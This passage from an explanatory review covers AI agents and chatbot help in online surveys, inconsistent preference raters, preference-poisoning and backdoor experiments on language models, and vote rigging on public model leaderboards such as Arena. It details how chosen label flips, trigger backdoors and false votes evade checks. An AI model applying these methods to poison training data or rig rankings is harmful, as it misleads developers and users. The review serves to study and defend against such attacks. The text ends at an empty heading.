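| Source | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
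| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

Not all of those who failed were AI agents. If the tests catch every agent and honest people online fail as often as those tested in person (2.4%), the failure rate is ε + 0.024(1 − ε), where ε is the share of agents. Prolific's 6% failure rate then implies that ε is 3.7% and that about 38% of those removed would be honest. On MTurk, where 41% failed, ε is 39.5% and fewer than 4% of those removed would be honest. The tests are therefore much safer to use on MTurk, where they are also needed most. The true shares of agents are probably lower, because people at home may paste text or look up answers.

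The samples are small, and Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from the rate for people tested in person. Zhang and colleagues therefore agree with the Prolific-funded study that Prolific has few AI agents and MTurk has a serious problem. They disagree more about the platforms in between, where 9% to 20% failed a test. Their tests can also catch people who paste or look things up, which probably explains part of the difference. MTurk matters less now because it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

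Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that could pass unnoticed. Their tests caught all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. They never caught the final version of a seventh agent, whose designer knew all five tests and could practise on them, but didn't try to evade one of them. This agent took 22.5 minutes to finish the survey, compared with 8.2 minutes for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

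The researchers conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to be worth using. That is convincing only for someone who wants the payment, rather than to change the survey's result. At that price, the 52 slanted answers in Westwood's example would cost about $320 to generate, although the attacker would still need 52 accounts that the panel accepted and selected. Running costs may also fall quickly as AI models become cheaper.

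The study also shows why the effect of removing respondents who fail the tests is hard to interpret. Respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk, compared with about 0.86 for people tested in person. Removing everyone who failed a test lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Zhang and colleagues take this to show that presumed AI answers can shift results. But people who use AI in surveys may sincerely think it is acceptable, so for this question the screen could be removing honest opinions along with false ones.

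### People who consult a chatbot

Many people who use AI in a survey still answer most of it themselves. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, distinguish this partial help from handing the whole study to an AI agent. Some partial help is honest, since some people only want a translation or better wording. An answer is deliberately false when someone submits a chatbot's opinion as their own, knowing they don't hold it.

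Estimates of how many participants use AI help vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that the share of participants giving AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on MTurk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants in 2025 and flagged about 9% of them. The flagged participants performed better than the others, so an analyst who removed only poor answers would have kept them. In a pilot study by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have been copying the question into a translator.

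Sehgal and colleagues instead observed ChatGPT use among 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly and had agreed to share their chat histories and records of past studies. They matched the two by time and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. It had contributed to 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%. About 68% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, but 21 workers (5%) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate would have been 0.4%.

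The low rate is reassuring for a typical study on Prolific. It covers tasks of every kind, while many of the higher estimates come from writing tasks, where workers are more tempted to use AI. It could be too low, because 76.5% of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month and the researchers couldn't see those conversations. It could also be too high for workers in general, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than others do.

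The same study also examined how candidly people report their own AI use, in a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. Others received a list of statements and reported only how many were true, which hid their answer to the one about AI use. This method gave an estimate of 14%, not significantly different from 11%. Yet 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, as in the observed group, the true figure would be at least 43%. Some people may have forgotten a single use or not counted it, and the observed group may not be typical. But the size of the gap suggests that many people didn't tell the truth, even when the list method hid their individual answers.

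Workers had little financial reason to avoid AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment. Even when a study's instructions explicitly banned AI, they approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision. Rilla and colleagues report that asking participants not to use AI and blocking copy and paste each reduce its use somewhat. But in one task, up to 24% of people used it after being asked not to.

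Preference ratings are especially vulnerable to undetected AI use. Prolific's detector for AI-assisted answers examines only open-ended questions, but more than half of the assisted submissions in the observed group involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer. A rater who pastes two AI answers into a chatbot and asks which is better submits only a click on A or B, so a detector has no text to analyse.

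If several raters consult the same chatbot, their choices will agree because they draw on the same source. A Dawid–Skene analysis would therefore give these raters more weight, as it does with colluders. A developer who pays for human judgements could then train a reward model largely on a chatbot's choices. Vetting workers across many tasks, as Sehgal and colleagues recommend, should work better than examining answers one at a time, because the heaviest chatbot users account for most of the assisted work.

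### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers can also screen preference raters by asking them to judge the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two existing datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, a rater had scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in different words.

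Such large contradictions weren't confined to a few people. For three pairs of PluriHarms requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also counted any difference of at least 15 points between similar requests as inconsistent, and 240 of 673 pairs of ratings met that threshold. That count is less persuasive because four of the seven pairs of requests differed in substance. In each of those four, one request deserved a higher rating, so a careful rater could have scored them 15 points apart.

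For 18.6% of the requests, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe this difference as the shift in the mean caused by filtering, but if the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

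Removing raters who contradict themselves can reverse a verdict. Suppose two of five raters call a request harmful and three call it harmless. If two of the three have contradicted themselves elsewhere and the developer removes them, the verdict changes from 3–2 for harmless to 2–1 for harmful. Yet the two removed raters may have meant what they said about this request.

People can contradict themselves without lying. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute most of the contradictions they examined in PRISM to people who had no real opinion or formed one on the spot. Contradictions persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so carelessness doesn't fully explain them either. A consistency check would also miss a liar who sticks to a plan.

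Removing inconsistent raters can also change whose values the developer counts. The less consistent raters were more permissive, so without them the data would favour a model that refuses more requests. This might be an improvement if their permissive ratings were mostly noise. But part of the pattern could come from the scale. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 can't contradict themselves by much, while people who see degrees of harm use the middle of the scale, where ratings can vary more. A consistency filter would then remove more of the people who weigh each case than of those who object to nearly everything.

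Age, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues examined explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude all of any group defined by those traits, but it could still exclude a point of view. A developer can check for this by comparing the average ratings of the people removed with those of the people kept, and by training with and without the removed people's ratings. Giving inconsistent raters less weight would be milder than removing them, but it would shift the result in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether either approach produces a better reward model.

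## Training experiments with false preference labels

Researchers have to train a model to find out whether false preference labels change its behavior. They falsify a known share of the labels in an existing preference dataset, train a reward model or a language model on the altered data, and compare that model with one trained on the original data.

Researchers call it preference poisoning when someone puts false labels in training data to change the trained model. The attacker might want to lower the model's overall quality, shift its answers on one subject, or plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. Ordinary benchmarks can reveal a fall in overall quality, but the developer has to ask the model about the affected subject to notice a shift there, and would have to guess the trigger to find a backdoor.

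### Early experiments

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers longer without making it noticeably less safe. Companies often charge by length, so longer answers cost users more. They used LLaMA-7B, a small open language model, and a dataset of about 330,000 pairs of answers in which people had marked the less harmful one. They flipped 5% of the labels, choosing pairs where the flip would favour a much longer answer but hardly affect what the reward model learned about safety.

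| Labels | Average answer length, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Test pairs where the reward model preferred the safer answer | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63 | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped, partly at random | 74 | 69.9% | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped, chosen | 86 | 69.0% | 9.9% |

Wang and colleagues found that flipping selected preference labels made answers 36% longer, while the reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only one percentage point. The share of harmful answers rose by a third, although they conclude that safety held up well. Their comparison with "random" flips is also imperfect, because they drew those flips only from pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, so these flips favoured longer answers too.

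They then planted a backdoor for questions beginning with "How". On those questions, the poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model 70% of the time, compared with 54% on other questions.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, added new pairs instead of flipping existing labels. In most of the new pairs, the preferred answer praised or criticised a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and on Stanford Human Preferences, which draws on votes from Reddit:

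| Dataset | Pairs added | Reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs | How often it preferred the planted answer to the one people had preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 4.6% | 71.8% before, 71.8% after | 22% before, 88% after |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 1% | 72.6% before, 72.7% after | 65% before, 90% after |

A developer who checked only accuracy on ordinary pairs would not have noticed the poisoning. In most of the experiments, a single round of training against a poisoned reward model was enough to double how often the language model produced the planted content. The clean reward model for the Reddit data already scored the planted answers higher 65% of the time, perhaps because an AI model had written them and Reddit users had written the others.

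Other researchers planted backdoors with more dangerous effects. Rando and Tramèr trained a model that seemed safe but gave prohibited answers whenever a secret trigger appeared, according to *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Pathmanathan and colleagues later found that poisoning about 0.5% of the data could be enough with DPO. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also found DPO easier to poison than PPO, the reinforcement-learning method that developers traditionally use with a separate reward model.

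Fu and colleagues tested many models with PoisonBench. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, report that these tests found a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and the effect. If this means that the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, going from 0.1% to 1% adds as much as going from 1% to 10%. Screening that caught half of the false labels would then undo only about 30% of the effect added by a tenfold increase in their share.

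### Why chosen flips do more harm than random ones

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, compared random and chosen flips directly. They trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety, then tested them on separate questions about safety and about ordinary chat. For the chosen flips, they examined the internal features of a clean reward model to find the pairs that taught it most about safety. The larger of their two reward models, with 3 billion parameters, scored as follows:

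| Labels flipped | Safety, random flips | Safety, chosen flips | Chat, random flips | Chat, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 94.9 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| 0.5% | 94.7 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| 1% | 94.5 | 84.2 | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| 2.5% | 93.9 | 82.2 | 89.1 | 90.8 |
| 5% | 93.9 | 75.1 | 84.6 | 90.5 |

About 500 chosen flips lowered the safety score by 8 points, while about 5,000 random flips lowered it by less than one. At 5%, the random flips reduced the chat score by 4.5 points, but the chosen flips didn't reduce it. A developer who tested only chat would therefore have missed the harm from the chosen flips. Ten times as many chosen flips did only about two and a half times the harm, which is roughly the pattern PoisonBench found.

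Random flips do little harm because they weaken every preference slightly but rarely reverse one. If answer A wins 73% of honest comparisons, flipping 5% of the labels at random lowers that to 70.7%. The reward model still learns that A is better, but by a slightly smaller margin.

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can concentrate them on one subject. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, of which 1,000 concern one company, and the attacker flips the labels on all 1,000. If a reward model trained on the original labels would agree with honest people on 72% of pairs about every subject, one trained on the altered labels might agree with them on only 28% of pairs about that company. Its overall accuracy would be 0.44 percentage points lower. With 2,000 test pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is about one point, so the developer would probably miss the change.

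Flips also do more harm if they all push the model in the same direction. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed this for DPO with a linear score, where each flip pushes the model in a fixed direction. Suppose that each of K flips pushes with a strength of at most B. Let μ be the greatest similarity between the directions of any two flips, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical or exactly opposite. Their combined push is then at most

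B√(K + μK(K − 1))

100 flips can push 100 times as hard as one if their directions are identical, but at most 10 times as hard if the directions are unrelated. A developer can also use the formula for reassurance, because an attacker with K flips can't produce a model that would take a stronger push to reach than K flips can give.

The researchers tested their attacks on small subsets of the Reddit data. In one test, they picked seven of 50 labels, worked out what model would result from flipping them, and used two algorithms to search for flips that would produce that model. Both algorithms found those seven. The model trained on the flipped labels was far closer to the target (a distance of about 0.012) than to the clean model (0.224). A solution had to exist because the researchers had built the target from known flips, but an attacker who starts with a target model may find that no set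 of flips produces it. Seven of 50 is also a large share of labels to flip (14%), although another test used only 10 of 401.

### Poisoning more than one stage

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on example answers before they train it on preferences. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor in both stages, using Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. When the team replaced 2% of these with harmful answers to prompts containing a trigger, the fine-tuned model complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

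Preference training on clean data brought that rate close to zero. Duan and colleagues saw a similar effect in an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, where clean preference training gradually weakened an association planted earlier. But in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments the backdoor was only dormant, and false preference labels could bring it back. These are their results for DPO with the smallest Qwen3 model:

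| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference labels flipped | Harmful requests answered when the trigger was present |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

With PPO, flipping 5% of the reward model's labels had almost no effect on its own. Combined with poisoned fine-tuning data, it restored the backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest one.

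Sanderson and colleagues conclude that attacks look negligible when each stage is tested separately but are dangerous in combination. The PPO result is good evidence for this, but the DPO result is weaker evidence because flipping 1.5% of the preference labels was already 93% effective on its own. They also treat 0.5% of one dataset plus 1% of another as equal to 1.5% of a single dataset. Since 0.5% of the refusal examples is only about 23 examples, the two attacks probably used different numbers of false examples.

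### Ratings from ordinary users

These attackers could all alter a training dataset. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied a less powerful attacker, a user who can only type prompts and rate the answers up or down. Some developers periodically retrain their models on such ratings, so one user's ratings can affect the answers everyone gets.

The team simulated a user who prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer, then approves the false answers and rejects the true ones. They trained Zephyr-7B, another small open model, on 2,000 ratings, including 200 from this user. They mostly used KTO, a method that learns from ratings of single answers instead of pairs. Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 5% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the user worded the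 prompts. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

Choosing between two statements is an easy test for the attacker, because the model is given the false statement. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model went back to its original answers, even in runs where 40% of up to 5,000 ratings were false. It took 5,000 false ratings among 10,000 to get false content into 16% of its answers. With computer code, however, 60% of the model's programs contained an insecure setting that the attacker had favoured after only 200 false ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

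They also describe the attack as about equally effective with DPO, but their numbers don't support this. With DPO, the model chose the false statement about 11% of the time and gave false content in 5% of open answers.

The number of false ratings mattered more than their share. One hundred were enough for a statistically significant effect on the financial news. With 10,000 ordinary ratings mixed in, so that about 1% were false, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. In a survey, a fixed number of liars matters less as more honest people answer the same question. Here the honest users were rating answers on other subjects, so their ratings did little to correct the false story. Nearly all the ratings about the story were false, even though false ratings were a small share of the whole dataset.

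### Defences and what they cost

Baumgärtner and colleagues found that detecting the planted pairs didn't work because the planted answers closely resembled genuine ones. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data reduced their effect, but presumably leaves each model with less data to learn from.

Shi and colleagues used their safety features to clean a dataset as well as to poison it. Removing the 4% of pairs that seemed least useful for safety training, or harmful to it, raised the larger reward model's safety score from 94.9 to 96.5 without lowering its chat score. Removing more than 4% gave smaller gains. They tested this only on the original dataset, without planted flips. The method might work even better on a dataset with planted flips, because flipping a label also reverses the pair's own safety score. The most damaging flips would then rank lowest, and the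 filter would delete them. But the developer would first need a reward model trained on trustworthy labels to calculate the scores.

The trimming methods that Yang and colleagues developed for DPO don't need clean labels. One of them, Trim-K, deletes the most influential pairs, and a gentler version gives those pairs less weight instead. When the attacker flipped the most influential 30% of the Reddit labels, the model trained with the gentler version diverged from the clean model by 0.064, which was worse than with deletion but much better than with no defence. In tests on three datasets, trimming and down-weighting reliably helped when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels and the developer also penalised movement away from the starting model. With fewer flips, the defence could distort the model more than the attack did, so a developer who expects 1% false labels could easily be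 better off without it. Yang and colleagues call 30% a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

If a program can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics, the developer can reward correct answers directly instead of training on preference labels. Sanderson and colleagues point out that an attacker then has no labels to falsify. This doesn't help with questions of taste or values, where developers rely on human judgement because no program can check the answer.

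### How realistic the experiments are

Nearly all the language models in these experiments had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models. Larger models may not be more resistant. Abbas and colleagues cite work by Bowen and colleagues in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden behaviour from poisoned data more easily than one with 1.5 billion. In Sanderson and colleagues' PPO experiments, only the smallest model resisted.

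A bigger weakness of these designs is how much access the attacker has to the data. Wang and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose about 16,500 labels from the whole dataset, which no ordinary rater could do. Raters usually can't choose which pairs they judge. If a developer assigns pairs at random and 5% of the raters reverse every choice about one company, about 95% of the labels on that company remain honest. An answer that would have won 73% of those comparisons still wins about 70.7%, the same as if 5% of the labels had been flipped at random. Random assignment is therefore a simple and strong defence against a small group of paid raters, but it offers no protection when users write their own prompts, as in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues.

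Most of the experiments also leave out any vetting of raters. Duan and colleagues note that crowdsourcing platforms test raters on questions with known answers and keep a trust score for each person. They acknowledge that their study assumes an attacker has access to the workforce. One of their attacks would pass such checks because it needs no false answers. The attacker submits images that look fine to people but that the reward model's image-reading component mistakes for something else. Honest raters prefer these images, and the reward model learns the wrong preferences from their labels. The attacker does need to know which image-reading component the developer uses.

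Evidence from a deployed system is more reassuring. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, studied public conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. About 30% of participants sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot, but many of them seem to have rated its answers sincerely. In hostile conversations, independent raters approved of 81% of the messages that users had liked and 77% of those that users hadn't rated. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. Likes were therefore somewhat informative even in hostile conversations, though less so than in ordinary ones.

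Xu and colleagues also tried removing users whose ratings often disagreed with a model's predictions. This raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 80.7% to 82.0%, and such a filter can also remove sincere people with unusual tastes. A reward model trained on labels from paid raters reached 88.8% with less than a quarter as many labels. The team had given these raters an introductory task and used the majority view of three people on each message. Part of this model's advantage may come from the test, because the test labels also came from paid raters.

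None of these studies documents a deployed model that someone changed with deliberately false ratings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real chat log in which a user praised a chatbot for an answer that broke its safety rules. Training on that praise could make the model less safe, but the user may well have meant it. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy, or excessive agreeableness, in GPT-4o as a known risk of learning from users. People can reward flattery without lying about what they like, so filtering out dishonest raters wouldn't prevent sycophancy. Hillel and colleagues reported their attack to major AI companies, but acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

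## Simulated vote manipulation on public model leaderboards

False preferences can change a public ranking even if nobody trains a model on them. Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two unnamed models, is an obvious target because its ranking is well known. Its operators renamed it LMArena and then, in late January 2026, Arena, as Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Defines "Best"?*. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), and the company reports tens of millions of visitors a month.

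Arena hides the models' names until after the vote and discards votes if an answer reveals a name, but visitors may still recognise a model from its style. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with Arena's developers to study this problem in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. For most of the 22 models they tested, they could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from that model. A company would find it even easier to recognise its own model.

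### Why votes on other models matter

Chatbot Arena has more than 190 models, so any one of them appears in only about 1% of comparisons. Someone who wants to promote a model and votes only when it appears wastes nearly all their prompts. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that votes on the other comparisons can also help promote the model.

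Suppose there are three models and 100 honest votes on each pair. A beats C in 70 votes, B beats C in 73, and A and B win 50 each against one another. If C's Bradley–Terry score is set at 0, the scores that best fit these votes are 0.90 for A and 0.94 for B, so B is first. Now someone who wants A to win casts five false votes for C over B:

| | B's record against C | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
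| Honest votes | 73 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| With five false votes | 73 of 105 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

A takes first place although none of the false votes involved A. The formula estimates all the scores together, so B's losses to C lower B's score and raise C's. A's score then rises slightly because A has wins over C. Voting for A directly against B would have taken four false votes, only one fewer than the five used here.

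### How many false votes it takes

Min and colleagues used about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models. They kept 90% of these as the existing record, added false votes to promote a target model, and recalculated the ranking. They report that hundreds of false votes can be enough to raise a model's rank, but their main tests added 20,000, or about 1.3% of the total. When the attacker voted falsely only in comparisons that included the target, it rose by an average of about four places. When the attacker used every comparison, it rose by about ten. Even when the target never appeared in the new comparisons, it rose by five or six places.

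These gains look larger than they are, because the target models started at about 92nd place on average. Moving from 92nd to 82nd would interest few customers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues also simulated changes at the top of the ranking. Their attacker voted only after recognising the target, so they counted the votes and the total number of prompts separately:

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
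|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The vote counts seem to leave out votes the attacker would cast after wrongly recognising the target, which the simulation assumed would happen 5% of the time. Over 206,000 prompts, that would produce about 10,000 votes in comparisons that didn't include the target, roughly three times as many votes as the table shows. The number of prompts is therefore a better guide to the effort involved, and Arena can limit prompts.

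In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated adding false votes to a smaller public dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Up to 10,000 false votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, and gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000. The easiest models to raise had scores just below those of several others. They also found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text ranking now has more than 5 million votes, so if this pattern continues, a gain that took 2,000 false votes in the small dataset would take about 100,000 there.

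### Manipulation without false votes

Someone can also distort the ranking with honest votes by choosing prompts that suit a particular model. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding up to 10,000 votes in whichever language favoured the target model. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place with prompts in Hungarian, and another from 46th to 32nd with prompts in Scots. No screen for false answers would catch these votes, since each one could be sincere.

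However, the added votes were copies of existing ones, and a language could qualify with as few as 20 comparisons. A model's best language out of about 40 will often be one where it was lucky, and copying those votes thousands of times makes the luck look like skill. Real visitors writing new prompts in Scots might well prefer other models. The results for common languages or broad subjects are more convincing. When the team grouped prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics, models still rose by up to 14 places.

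Companies could also enter extra models to raise their own model's rank. If model A does better against model C than their scores predict, adding copies of C gives A more of those comparisons. Ten copies of the most helpful model usually raised the target model by one to seven places, and once by 15. An alternative formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. As a simpler defence, the operator, who already decides which models to list, could refuse to list many similar ones at once.

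### Defences and their costs

Huang, Nasr and colleagues judged defences by how much they would add to an attacker's costs. They estimated that attacking a leaderboard with no defences would cost about $440, almost all of it for learning to recognise the target model. An attacker who has to log in with a verified email address or phone number needs many accounts, especially if each can submit only a few prompts a day. Honest visitors usually have such an account already, though some may vote differently once they are no longer anonymous.

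If a leaderboard ignored votes on repeated prompts, an attacker would have to prepare for each new prompt, at an added cost of about $2.20 each. Moving from fifth to fourth place would then cost about $40,000, and moving from fifth to first about $450,000. That might deter an enthusiast, but perhaps not a large company. The defence also fails if the attacker can recognise the model without preparation, as its owner might.

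Arena can also look for users with unusual voting patterns. Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested each user's votes against the normal pattern and accepted a 1% chance of flagging an honest user. In a log with about 490,000 voter identifiers, that rate could produce almost 5,000 false alarms. The test caught attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but not those who followed the published ranking. Adding random noise to the published scores would help expose these attackers, but would make the ranking less accurate.

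Min and colleagues tried deleting individual votes that contradict the existing scores. In the strictest version, they removed any win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning. The attack still raised its target model by six or seven places. The filter would also considerably distort honest data. If 100 new honest votes split 73 to 27 between two models, it would delete all 27 votes for the weaker model, and the stronger one would appear to win every time. Making accounts harder to obtain seems a better defence, because it doesn't require guessing which surprising votes are false.

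### Rankings that depend on a few votes

A ranking can be fragile even if every vote is honest. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place. In one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two of 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both votes were losses to much lower-ranked models, which were 43rd and 45th.

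As in reward-model training, the most surprising results push the scores hardest. If a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a loss pushes its score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up. A vote for a much weaker model therefore has a large effect, whether the vote is false or comes from someone who preferred that model's answer.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the approach to flipping and adding votes. They used seven datasets, two of them from sport, and allowed changes equal to at most 5% of the data. These are the numbers of changes that each team found sufficient to replace the leader:

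| Dataset | Comparisons | Dropped (Huang, Shen and colleagues) | Dropped (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Flipped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | None found |
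| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Both teams used fast approximate searches, so smaller sets of votes may exist. For WebDev Arena, one search found a set of 179 votes to delete, while the other found a set of 18. Flipping a vote is the most efficient change because it removes a vote for one model and adds one for the other.

The results for added votes are less reliable. Adding a win for the runner-up over the leader should narrow the gap at least as much as deleting one of the leader's wins over the runner-up. Yet 92 deletions changed the leader in MT-Bench, while no set of up to about 167 additions did. The search for additions may have been too restrictive.

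Rankings from MT-Bench, a set of 80 designed questions, were much steadier than those from crowd votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and careful questions are the reason. The experts are probably not the whole explanation, because even with an AI judge, changing the MT-Bench leader took deleting 40 of 2,400 votes (1.7%), compared with only 0.02% of votes in the AI-judged Chatbot Arena data. MT-Bench also compares just six models, which makes a near-tie for first place less likely.

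The small numbers mean that the leader's margin was narrow, as in a close election poll that a few dozen slanted answers could reverse. None of this is evidence of cheating, and the basketball result doesn't suggest that someone fixed 17 games. If two models are almost equally good, which one is first hardly matters to a user, though it may matter a lot to the companies selling them.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which counted a reversal between two neighbouring models only if their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap afterwards. Meeting this test took about 13 times as many changes on average. In the Chatbot Arena data, which contained 57,477 votes, reversing the models in 22nd and 23rd place took two deletions under the ordinary test and 19 under the stricter one. Readers who treat models with overlapping intervals as tied are therefore much harder to mislead,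 although 19 votes is still a very small share of the total.

Random changes did far less harm than chosen ones, as in the training experiments. Flipping thirty chosen votes visibly disturbed the overall order of the Chatbot Arena models, whereas thirty random changes barely affected it. Larger amounts of noise do have an effect, and Huang, Shen and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. A few visitors who vote as a joke, with no favourite in mind, are therefore a small problem compared with an organised group.

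### Honest voters who change their minds

Votes can change over time because voters become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. The share of votes for "both answers are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, this share rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

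The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts hardly changed the result. The most likely explanation is that people had grown used to better models. When voters did choose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

A company that saw only its own model's results might suspect a campaign against it. A detector that used the 2023 votes as its standard of normal behaviour would also flag an honest voter. Under that standard, someone who cast 200 votes on these pairs would reject both answers about 31 times, but an honest voter in 2024 would do so about 47 times. The chance of that many rejections under the 2023 standard is well below 1%.

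Comparing models helps to distinguish the two explanations. A campaign against one model should mainly affect that model's results, but rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models with enough votes. When the researchers subtracted the change in other models' pairs, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This method would be less useful against an attacker who spreads false votes across the whole ranking, as in the simulations by Min and colleagues.

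Other honest behaviour also adds noise. In a dataset of 135,634 votes, Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these comparisons even though the answers often barely differed. In September 2025 a new image generator brought many visitors who asked for pictures in parts of the site that couldn't produce them. The team filtered out those requests, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

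### What is known about the live site

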